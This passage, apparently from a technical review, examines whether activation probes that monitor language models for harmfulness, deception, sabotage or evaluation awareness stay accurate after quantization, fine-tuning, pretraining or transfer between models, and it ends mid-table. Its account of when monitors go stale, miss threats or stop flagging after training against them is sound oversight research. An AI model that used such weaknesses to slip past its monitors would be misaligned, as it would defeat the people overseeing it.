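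The same problem can explain why retraining might work when an alignment map does not, a case the diagnostic table omits. Either the map is poor, perhaps because it was fitted on too little relevant text, or the old and new probes rely on different features.

### Attention and MLP outputs

Most of the probes discussed so far read the residual stream, but a monitor can also read a single block's output. For instance, the evaluation-awareness probes mentioned earlier read each layer's output before the model adds it to the stream.

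*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight points within each layer, using more than 144,000 linear probes on image and language models. The usual choice, the residual stream after the last layer, was rarely the best. Choosing both the layer and the point within it improved accuracy much more than choosing only the layer of the residual stream. In image models, the MLP's hidden neurons, read just after their non-linear function, were the best place to probe in 64.8% of 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for the residual stream.

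These figures overstate how well the winning choices perform, because Odonnat and colleagues selected those choices by their scores on the test data. Fixed choices give a fairer estimate. In image models, always reading the last layer's hidden neurons captured 42% of the possible gain on average. In language models, reading the input to the MLP about 60% of the way through the network captured 86%.

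A probe trained where a feature is easiest to read may transfer poorly to other layers. The numbering of an MLP's hidden neurons is arbitrary in each layer, as it is for experts, so there is no reason to expect a probe on the neurons of layer 20 to work on those of layer 21. The outputs of attention blocks and MLPs share the axes of the residual stream, but each output contains only what that block adds. A feature written only at layer 12 is therefore missing from the outputs of layer 13's blocks, even though it remains in the stream.

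The best fixed place in language models is easier to work with. The input to the MLP is the residual stream after the normalisation step, which in many models divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate $i$ by a learned gain $\gamma_i$. The division removes the overall growth in scale. The gains differ between layers, but they are part of the model's weights, so a developer can correct for them without any data by using

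$$w'_i = w_i\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma'_i},$$

where $\gamma'_i$ is the gain at the new layer. The probe then measures along the same direction of the rescaled stream at both layers. Any rotation between the layers would remain. Odonnat and colleagues trained a new probe at every location, so their results do not show how well a frozen one would do.

### Reading several layers at once

Instead of moving one probe, a developer can train a probe at each of several layers and combine their scores. This does not require the layers to share coordinates. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this for sabotage and deception, reading six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The score at layer $\ell$ is

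$$s_\ell = \frac{w_\ell \cdot h_\ell}{\kappa_\ell} + b_\ell,$$

where $\kappa_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, measured on 512 training examples. Each layer has its own direction and offset, and dividing by $\kappa_\ell$ puts the activations on a similar scale.

The scores can be combined in several ways. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) describes LayerMix, which selects a band of layers by cross-validation and takes a plain average of their probes. The paper compares LayerMix with CLAP, which learns to weight the layers differently for each input.

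How much an average helps depends on whether the probes make the same mistakes. For $n$ probes, each with separation $s$ and with noise correlated at $\rho$ between any two of them, the average has a separation of

$$s \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}.$$

Six probes that each have a separation of 1.5 (an AUROC of 0.856) reach a combined AUROC of 0.967 if $\rho = 0.2$, but only 0.877 if $\rho = 0.8$. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so combining probes from widely spaced layers is likely to help more.

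*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports that restricting its detector to one layer lowered its score by 5.8 points on Llama 2 7B, 4.3 on Llama 3 8B, 1.9 on Qwen3 4B and 5.0 on Falcon 7B. The Qwen figure may be mostly noise, since removing another part of the method raised the score on that model by 1.1 points.

Nordby and colleagues report much larger gains for deception. Combining layers improved AUROC by 29% on an insider-trading test and by 78% on a test in which the model is under pressure to give harmful false answers. If these are relative improvements, the single-layer AUROC on the second test was at most 0.56, since AUROC cannot exceed 1. According to the paper, single-layer probes are weak because the best layer varies between models and tasks. Another possible reason is that the same feature can be active at different layers for different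 tokens, a finding from the study of multi-layer SAEs discussed earlier.

Within one model, training probes at several layers takes little more work than training one at a single layer. One run over the labelled examples yields the activations at every layer, and the same labels apply to all of them because the model's behaviour does not depend on where the probe reads. Moving a frozen probe saves much work only if the labelled examples are no longer available. Even then, fitting a new probe to the old one's scores on fresh, unlabelled text would usually be better than leaving $w$ unchanged, provided the text includes enough examples of what the monitor is meant to catch.

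## Moving a monitor between checkpoints of one model

An update usually changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so layer 12 is the same place in the network before and after. The third premise is that the monitored feature stays at that layer, in the same coordinates, when the weights change. If it does not, a frozen probe becomes stale, meaning it loses accuracy.

### Quantization and fine-tuning

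Two common kinds of update are quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization stores the weights with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. A popular low-cost method, LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix and $r = 16$, the correction has 73,728 trainable numbers, compared with 5.3 million in the matrix. The developer can apply the correction separately each time the model runs, or merge it into $W$. QLoRA trains the correction on top of a quantized model.

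Even small LoRA corrections can move a feature far. Each rank-$r$ correction can change its matrix's output in only $r$ directions, but LoRA usually corrects several matrices in every layer, and later layers process activations that earlier corrections have already changed.

### How often monitors become stale

Duan tested frozen probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four monitors:

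- **Harmfulness:** harmful and harmless prompts from a public collection, WildGuardMix.
- **Privacy:** texts with and without personal information.
- **Refusal:** unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them, from the XSTest collection.
- **High stakes:** synthetic prompts that present the same topics with high or low stakes.

Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples, 70% of them for training. At each of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), Duan trained five linear probes on different subsamples of the training data. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after chat formatting.

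The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization and seven kinds of fine-tuning. Three of the fine-tuned versions used LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), three had the same adapters merged into the weights, and one used a QLoRA adapter for safety. Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the planned 2,880 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe.

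Duan set the criteria before the full run. To be included, a probe needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update, and all of them met this threshold. A "big drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
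| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast does not depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop. The rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning at any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because, unlike fine-tuning, it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps most of the activations in place.

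The fine-tuning rates are less precise than the large counts make them look, because the 720 LoRA results come from only six trained corrections, three per model. The merged versions add almost no new evidence, since merging should change nothing except rounding, and the two sets of big drops overlapped by 98%. The overlap does show that the new weights cause the staleness, whichever way the developer serves them. Duan separately trained the safety correction from three random seeds, and the median changes in AUROC differed by at most 0.024.

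It is also unclear whether QLoRA is worse than LoRA. The QLoRA correction was for safety only, while the LoRA figures average over three purposes. The ten-point gap in big drops could therefore come from the safety training instead of the quantized base.

### Privacy probes fail most

The monitors differed as much as the updates did:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Failures | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives |
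|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of each monitor's results come from quantization, and only 16 of the 768 big drops followed it. After fine-tuning alone, between 82% and 86% of the privacy probes had a big drop and 43% failed. The privacy probes also started closest to the 0.70 line, which accounts for some of their failures.

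The high-stakes monitor lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but almost 12 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The recall figures at 1% are noisy because each monitor was tested on at most about 150 negative examples, so the threshold depended on the one or two that scored highest.

Duan offers two reasons why privacy is so fragile. Exact details such as a phone number may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning also trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information.

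The second reason can't be the full explanation, because the refusal monitor stayed stable even when the fine-tuning targeted refusals. But that monitor's labels mark whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it, and a model can change how it responds to unsafe prompts while still recognising them in the same way.

The kind of update mattered more than the layer's depth. Quantization had little effect at any of the six layers. LoRA harmed probes at most of them, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers. A developer therefore can't rely on moving the monitor to a shallower or deeper layer to prevent staleness.

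### Drift and repair

Fine-tuning could make a frozen probe fail by erasing the feature or by changing its direction. To find out which, Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if an update reduced a probe's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.850, a new probe that recovered 98% of the loss would reach 0.948.

As with layers, a retrained probe might be detecting a different feature. A second experiment gives better evidence because it keeps the old probe. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints, fitted an alignment map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. If the probe works again after mapping, the new activations must still contain what it measured, or something else that predicts it.

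Duan tested this repair on 216 combinations, of which 105 were not stale enough to need it. The map repaired all the other 111. To count as repaired, a probe had to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. The results were well above this lenient standard. Privacy probes had lost 0.13–0.15 in AUROC and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951.

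Duan fitted the map on one set of prompts and tested it on another. As controls, Duan used random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs, which matched each new activation with an old one from another prompt. The probes did much worse with both. These controls are easy to beat, though. A map fitted to shuffled pairs can learn almost nothing except the average activation. Beating them rules out a trivial success but doesn't show how well the map preserves rare features.

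Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but AUROC, which ignores the threshold, could not have revealed such a need.

One map serves every monitor at a given layer, so a developer with ten monitors there needs to fit it only once. It does require access to both checkpoints, or at least to the old model's activations on a fixed set of prompts, which the developer would have to save before the update. (Anchored probes, which describe activations by their distance to reference examples, are another way to deal with fine-tuning.)

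This repair would be most useful for monitors whose labels may have to be remade after an update, such as monitors of deception. The four monitors need it less because their labels describe the prompt and stay valid. The closest evidence for deception monitors is a check on 12 combinations in which probes read the model's response. The AUROC of these probes fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

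The benchmark also covers only linear probes on two fairly small models, and one of the four monitors is synthetic. Without that monitor, the contrast is stronger, with LoRA causing big drops in 48% of cases, QLoRA in 59% and quantization in 2.5%.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

Checking every monitor after every update takes a lot of work, so Duan trained models to predict the change in AUROC from information available beforehand. The inputs included the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, the length of its weight vector and the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

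The baselines were simple lookup tables, such as one of the average change for each update at each layer. The table below shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the predictor ranked every case correctly.

| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
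| One of the two models | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The largest gain came from predicting a family of updates left out of the predictor's training data. Part of this gain may be spurious, because LoRA and merged LoRA count as separate families, so when Duan left one out, a nearly identical family remained in the training data. The predictor could learn from that family because its inputs described each update's purpose, while a table organised by update family had no entry for the missing one.

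The gain was small for an unseen model, which is the case that matters most to a developer with a new model. Still, the predictions could help decide which monitors to check first. When only 30% of the cases could be rechecked, ranking them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends this only for setting priorities, not as a substitute for measurement.

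### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

Duan measured how well the probes ranked examples and how much they could detect at a given false-positive rate, but did not test what happens if the developer keeps the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on 16 updates between public checkpoints. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model.

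In 18 tests, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and no probe was stale by Duan's criteria. Yet the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. The table shows seven of the 18 tests. A ratio of 1 means the false-positive rate did not change.

| Update | Ratio of false-positive rates | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
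| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
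| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the monitor went from flagging 1% of harmless prompts to flagging 15%. Its recall also doubled, so a developer who tested it only on attacks would have thought it had improved. The second Mistral update had the opposite effect, raising the share of harmful prompts the monitor missed from 26% to 63%. That update also changed how the model encodes token positions, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

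Most of these changes follow from the mean and spread of the scores that harmless prompts receive. If the scores are normally distributed, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, the false-positive rate at threshold $T$ changes by a factor of

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

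Suppose a monitor's scores on negative examples are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate. If an update to the model raises the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the false-positive rate at that threshold rises to about 10%. The shift in the mean alone would have raised it to 6%.

A developer can compute $G$ from stored harmless prompts without new labels. Shire and Kim applied this check across many layers. It flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of the cases with such a change.

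Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within about 4% of its target on average. Alignment maps were less reliable. With a ridge map, a form of least squares that favours small weights, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map limited to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 of them.

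A likely reason is that least-squares predictions vary less than the values they predict. If a map recovers 80% of the variance in the scores, the standard deviation shrinks by about 11%, and the rate at a threshold set for 1% falls to about 0.5%. A developer who uses a map should therefore also reset the threshold.

Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study in which alignment sometimes left a probe less accurate than the frozen original. The perfect repair rate in Duan's benchmark may not hold for other models and updates.

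### From base model to assistant

Turning a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant takes far more training than a small LoRA correction. Even so, most of the evidence suggests that it leaves frozen probes' rankings of inputs largely intact.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applies probes trained on four base models to the developer's instruction-tuned version of each model and to another version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest prompts, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

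The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes should have kept 82–86% of the available separation if rotation were the only cause of loss. They kept 88–98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the score. Most of 38 directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to this feature.

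The transferred probes still scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than new probes trained on the successors. The successors were slightly easier to probe than the base models, which hid some of the loss from transfer. The threshold again transferred less well than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of a set of alarming but harmless prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

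Two other studies report successful transfer to instruction-tuned models:

- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests probes for true and false statements on Mistral 7B. On statements about cities, translations, inventors and animals, the base model's probes were between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better than probes trained on the instruction-tuned model.
- *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) finds that base-model probes often predict information that the tuned model refuses to give. They did significantly worse for some properties of political figures and invented names, although probes trained on the tuned model often did poorly there too.

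These results seem to conflict with the high rate of staleness in Duan's benchmark. The XSTest results fit fairly well, because Duan's most stable monitor used the same prompt collection, but the harmfulness results are harder to reconcile. Both studies used prompts from WildGuardMix, yet Duan found many big drops and Shire and Kim found none in their 18 main tests. The choice of layer does not explain this difference. When Shire and Kim tested every second layer in their first group of models, AUROC fell enough for the monitor to count as stale in only two of 156 combinations.

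Which tokens the probes read may be part of the explanation. Duan's probes read only the final token after chat formatting. Shire and Kim averaged over all the tokens of the text, and the XSTest study averaged over the last eight tokens of the unformatted prompt.

Experiments in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) suggest that this difference could be important. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In two of the models, Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints to see which ones carried the change. From the middle layers onwards, the activations at the question and answer positions, which come after the text, carried it, rather than those of the text itself.

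If this holds more generally, a monitor that reads the text should become outdated less often than one that reads the tokens just before the answer. Shire and Kim also trained their probes on about five times as many examples as Duan and used validation to choose the regularisation strength, which limits the size of a probe's weights. Both differences could make the probes less sensitive to small changes in unrelated features. Testing the same probes at both positions would help separate these explanations.

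Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on preferences or rewards. The first stage seems to move features most. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes that detect whether an OLMo model is being tested. The probe directions from the post-trained stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 (44°) in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 (34°) in the 32-billion-parameter version.

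*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also finds the largest change at this stage in OLMo 2 7B. The accuracy of probes for information in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Similarly, in Shire and Kim's OLMo 2 tests, the false-positive rate rose nearly sixfold at the first stage and by about 5% at each of the next two. But the prompt also changed from plain text to a chat format at that first stage, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the rise.

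### Between differently fine-tuned versions

A developer may also want one probe to work on several fine-tuned versions of the same model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained 20 versions of Qwen3 8B to keep one of five words secret. Some versions gave hints and others refused. Half of the 20 were also trained on ordinary conversations. Probes trained to identify the secret word in one kind of version transferred to many of the others.

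The probes may have been detecting traces of the training data instead of the word itself. Versions with the same secret word shared much of their training data, and probes could identify the word from activations with over 98% accuracy even when the model was answering unrelated questions, such as sums. This would matter for a monitor if the model learned the same concept from different training data.

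*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a frozen probe can also stop flagging the property it was meant to flag if developers use its score as a training signal, although a new probe can still detect it.

### Features during pretraining

Pretraining changes a model far more than any later update. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed SAE features through the training of two small language models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to the final step, 143,000, and matched features one-to-one between successive checkpoints by the correlation of their activations. They accepted only matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

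Survival depended strongly on how broadly a feature was active at step 1,000:

| Model | Broadest quarter of features | Narrowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 43% survived to the end | 0.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 38% | 0.4% |

A feature counted as surviving only if it had a match at all five later checkpoints. If the chance of a match were the same at each checkpoint, 43% survival would correspond to an 85% chance per checkpoint, and 0.6% survival to a 36% chance. One missed match is enough for a feature to count as lost, even if the model still has it.

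Some of the apparent deaths are therefore probably due to the SAE instability described earlier, especially since the researchers trained these SAEs for only 4,000 steps, with batches of 64. The narrow features are also the most relevant to safety monitors, since requests for malware are rare in ordinary text. The study counts only features active on at least 0.5% of tokens, so it leaves out the rarest ones.

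The most useful result for monitoring comes from roughly 50 features in each model that lasted through most of training. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through, these features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end, but their decoder vectors were still almost unrelated to the final ones. The match in tokens is partly by design, since Stecher and colleagues selected the features for stable activations.

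The model's predictions also depend on the feature's direction. When the researchers replaced the decoder vectors in the smaller model's final SAE with those from step 1,000, the prediction loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). So a feature can keep its function throughout training while its direction changes almost entirely. A probe frozen at step 1,000 would fail on such a feature, even though the first premise holds.

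Crosscoders avoid matching separate SAEs by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, and the lengths of these vectors show where it is present. For two checkpoints, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert d_2 \rVert}{\lVert d_1 \rVert + \lVert d_2 \rVert}.$$

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the second, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. The measure ignores direction, so a frozen probe could still fail on a feature that scores 0.5. The cosine between $d_1$ and $d_2$ would be more informative.

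The feature may also not be very readable yet at an early checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports the error of truth probes retrained at successive checkpoints of OLMo 3. With a million labelled examples, the error on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. Freezing a probe early would therefore forgo this improvement, even if the feature's direction never moved.

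### A probe that lasts through training

One kind of probe kept most of its accuracy over a long stretch of pretraining. To estimate a model's performance during training without having it write out answers to test questions, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, used probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. The probes measured competence on tasks such as mathematics and coding, not a safety property.

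The comparison covers two main designs. The "submodel" probe is a small transformer that receives the activations from every layer of the main model. The other design adds a LoRA correction to the main model's own weights. The table shows each design's average performance over six sets of questions at a later checkpoint, alongside that of a new probe trained at that checkpoint.

| Probe and model | AUROC where trained | Same probe later | New probe at the later checkpoint |
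|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel, OLMo 3 7B, step 200,000 to 1,400,000 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| LoRA, OLMo 3 7B, step 200,000 to 1,400,000 | 0.674 | 0.583 | 0.674 |
| Submodel, Apertus 8B, step 400,000 to 2,627,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |

At the final OLMo checkpoint, the submodel probe from step 200,000 still scored 0.751, while the LoRA probe had fallen to 0.568. Liu and colleagues explain that the LoRA correction fits one particular set of weights and becomes outdated as those weights change. They conclude that the submodel probe learns a relation between activations and correct answers that does not depend on specific weights.

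The submodel probe may instead be recognising difficult questions. A question that is hard at step 200,000 is probably still fairly hard at step 1,400,000, so a probe that measured only the question's difficulty could keep its AUROC without detecting anything about the model's ability. A classifier given only the text would test this, but the main baselines did not include one.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They added random noise to the model's weights, which reduced its average score from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. It still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but it failed to predict most of the drop in the model's score.

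The result is also weak evidence about the linear probes that most monitors use. A linear probe on the OLMo checkpoint at step 800,000 had an average AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the submodel probe. Because 0.58 is already close to the chance level of 0.5, the linear probe's performance had little room to drop at another checkpoint.

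## Moving a monitor between different models

Two checkpoints of one model may share coordinates because they descend from the same weights, but nothing aligns the axes of the residual streams of two models trained separately. Such models may still represent the same properties at similar depths, because they learned from similar text. Moving a monitor between them therefore tests whether this shared organisation is enough for the monitor to work without shared coordinates.

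Most pairs of models differ in width, so a linear probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are an exception, since both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained ordinary linear probes on each model and applied them unchanged to the same layer of the other. On multiple-choice trivia tasks, the average AUROC was 0.480, slightly below chance. Results by task ranged from 0.196 to 0.695 and often varied widely between runs, as we would expect from arbitrary directions.

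They then used a probe that describes each input by its distance to a fixed set of reference examples. This probe had an average AUROC of 0.940 when transferred between the same two models.

### Distances to shared anchors

Bakker and Louizos call the reference examples anchors. They pick 300 or 600 at random from the training data and run them, in the same order, through every model. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation of input $x$ at layer $\ell$ and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the new description of $x$ is

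$$r_\ell(x) = \big[\,s(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(a_k))\,\big], \qquad s(u, v) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}\right).$$

Each entry is the angle between the input's activation and an anchor's activation. The list has $k$ entries whatever the model's width.

The developer trains a linear probe on these lists of angles in the first model, using labelled examples, and then freezes it. To use the probe on the second model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once, computes each new input's angles to them, and gives those angles to the frozen probe. This requires no labels from the second model.

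Suppose model A has two dimensions and three anchors, at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. A harmful request has the activation $(0.50, 0.87)$ and a harmless one has $(0.94, 0.34)$. The probe takes the activation's angle to the first anchor, subtracts its angle to the second, and flags the request if the result is above 0. It does not use the third anchor. Model B has three dimensions and represents A's $(p, q)$ as $(0, -2q, 2p)$. Model C represents it as $(2p, q)$.

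| Model | Request | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 | Angle to anchor 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Harmful | 60° | 30° | 15° | 30 |
| A and B | Harmless | 20° | 70° | 25° | −50 |
| C | Harmful | 41° | 49° | 14° | −8 |
| C | Harmless | 10° | 80° | 16° | −69 |

The scores in B are identical to those in A, because rotating all the activations or changing their lengths doesn't change the angles. Model C stretches one axis, which changes the angles. In C, the probe still ranks the harmful request above the harmless one, but the harmful request's score falls below the old threshold. Adding the same vector to every activation would also change the angles. Anchors therefore work best when two models differ mainly by a rotation and a change of scale.

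### One layer or all of them

To use a probe on $r_\ell$, we still have to choose a layer in each model. Bakker and Louizos match layers by relative depth, $\ell/(L-1)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and the first is layer 0. A relative depth of 0.8 is closest to layer 25 in a 32-layer model and layer 18 in a 24-layer model.

Their main method avoids this choice by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector, $g(x) = (h_0(x), \dots, h_{L-1}(x))$, and measuring one angle to each anchor. For Llama 3.1 8B, $g(x)$ has 131,072 numbers, but the probe's input has only one number per anchor.

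The layers do not count equally. The cosine between two joined vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines at each layer:

$$\cos\big(g(x), g(a)\big) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\lVert h_\ell(x) \rVert\, \lVert h_\ell(a) \rVert}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g(a) \rVert}\, \cos\big(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(a)\big).$$

If a model has two layers and the second layer's activations have four times the norm of the first's, the weights are 1/17 and 16/17. Bakker and Louizos join the layers without rescaling them, and activations usually grow with depth, so the later layers probably get most of the weight.

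### How much performance survives

Bakker and Louizos tested four kinds of probe. Just before a model answers a trivia question, the first predicts which option it will choose and the second predicts which option is correct. The third predicts whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, will label the model's reply unsafe. The fourth reads the first 128 tokens of a solution to a maths problem and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

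The trivia and safety tests use six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The maths test uses four. Each model in turn serves as the new one, and the developer picks the probe that worked best on the other models. This "calibrated" transfer uses no labels from the new model but needs labelled data for several old ones.

The last column of the table gives the share of the anchored probe's above-chance performance that remains after the move, $(\text{AUROC}_{\text{moved}} - 0.5)/(\text{AUROC}_{\text{same}} - 0.5)$. The trivia rows use two-option questions.

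| Prediction and dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct answer, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | Over 99% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
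| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The share kept, averaged over datasets, was 99% for the chosen answer, 91% for the correct answer, 88% for maths and 85% for unsafe replies. On maths, the moved probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model.

Using all the layers was mostly a convenience, since a single layer worked about as well. When Bakker and Louizos chose the best relative depth using only the old models, single-layer anchored probes matched the all-layer version on BeaverTails (0.864), scored slightly lower on Toxic-chat (0.820 against 0.836) and scored slightly higher on maths (0.785 against 0.780).

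A stricter experiment hid the identities of 600 anchors and used an algorithm to match them between two models from only the distances among the anchors within each model. The algorithm matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random guesses. Although most of the matches were wrong, safety probes reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 when the true identities were known and 0.548 with random matching. This is strong evidence of shared organisation, though much of it comes from related models. Between model families, the algorithm matched only 5–10% of anchors correctly.

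The similarity of two models' anchor distances poorly predicted whether a particular probe would transfer between them. Its rank correlation with the share of performance the probe kept was 0.21 overall and about zero on Toxic-chat. A developer therefore can't use this similarity in place of a test on labelled data.

### Is the probe reading the truth or the answer?

The TruthfulQA result is weak mainly because of one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464 on Llama, although a probe trained on Llama itself did well. Llama was also the least accurate of the six models, choosing the right option 55.8% of the time. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, a model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the AUROC of probes moved into it.

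A simple explanation is that the moved probes mostly detect which answer the model favours. If the model is usually right, such a probe will also predict the correct answer. With two equally common options, a probe that detected only the model's choice would have an AUROC about equal to the model's accuracy, which averaged 69% on TruthfulQA, 87% on MMLU and 96% on SciQ. A probe that also detected how strongly the model favoured its choice could score higher. The moved probes' AUROCs of 0.73, 0.96 and 0.99 fit this pattern.

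It would also explain an odd result from three Llama models of different sizes. Rows show where the probe was trained and columns where it was tested, on questions from MMLU.

| Trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
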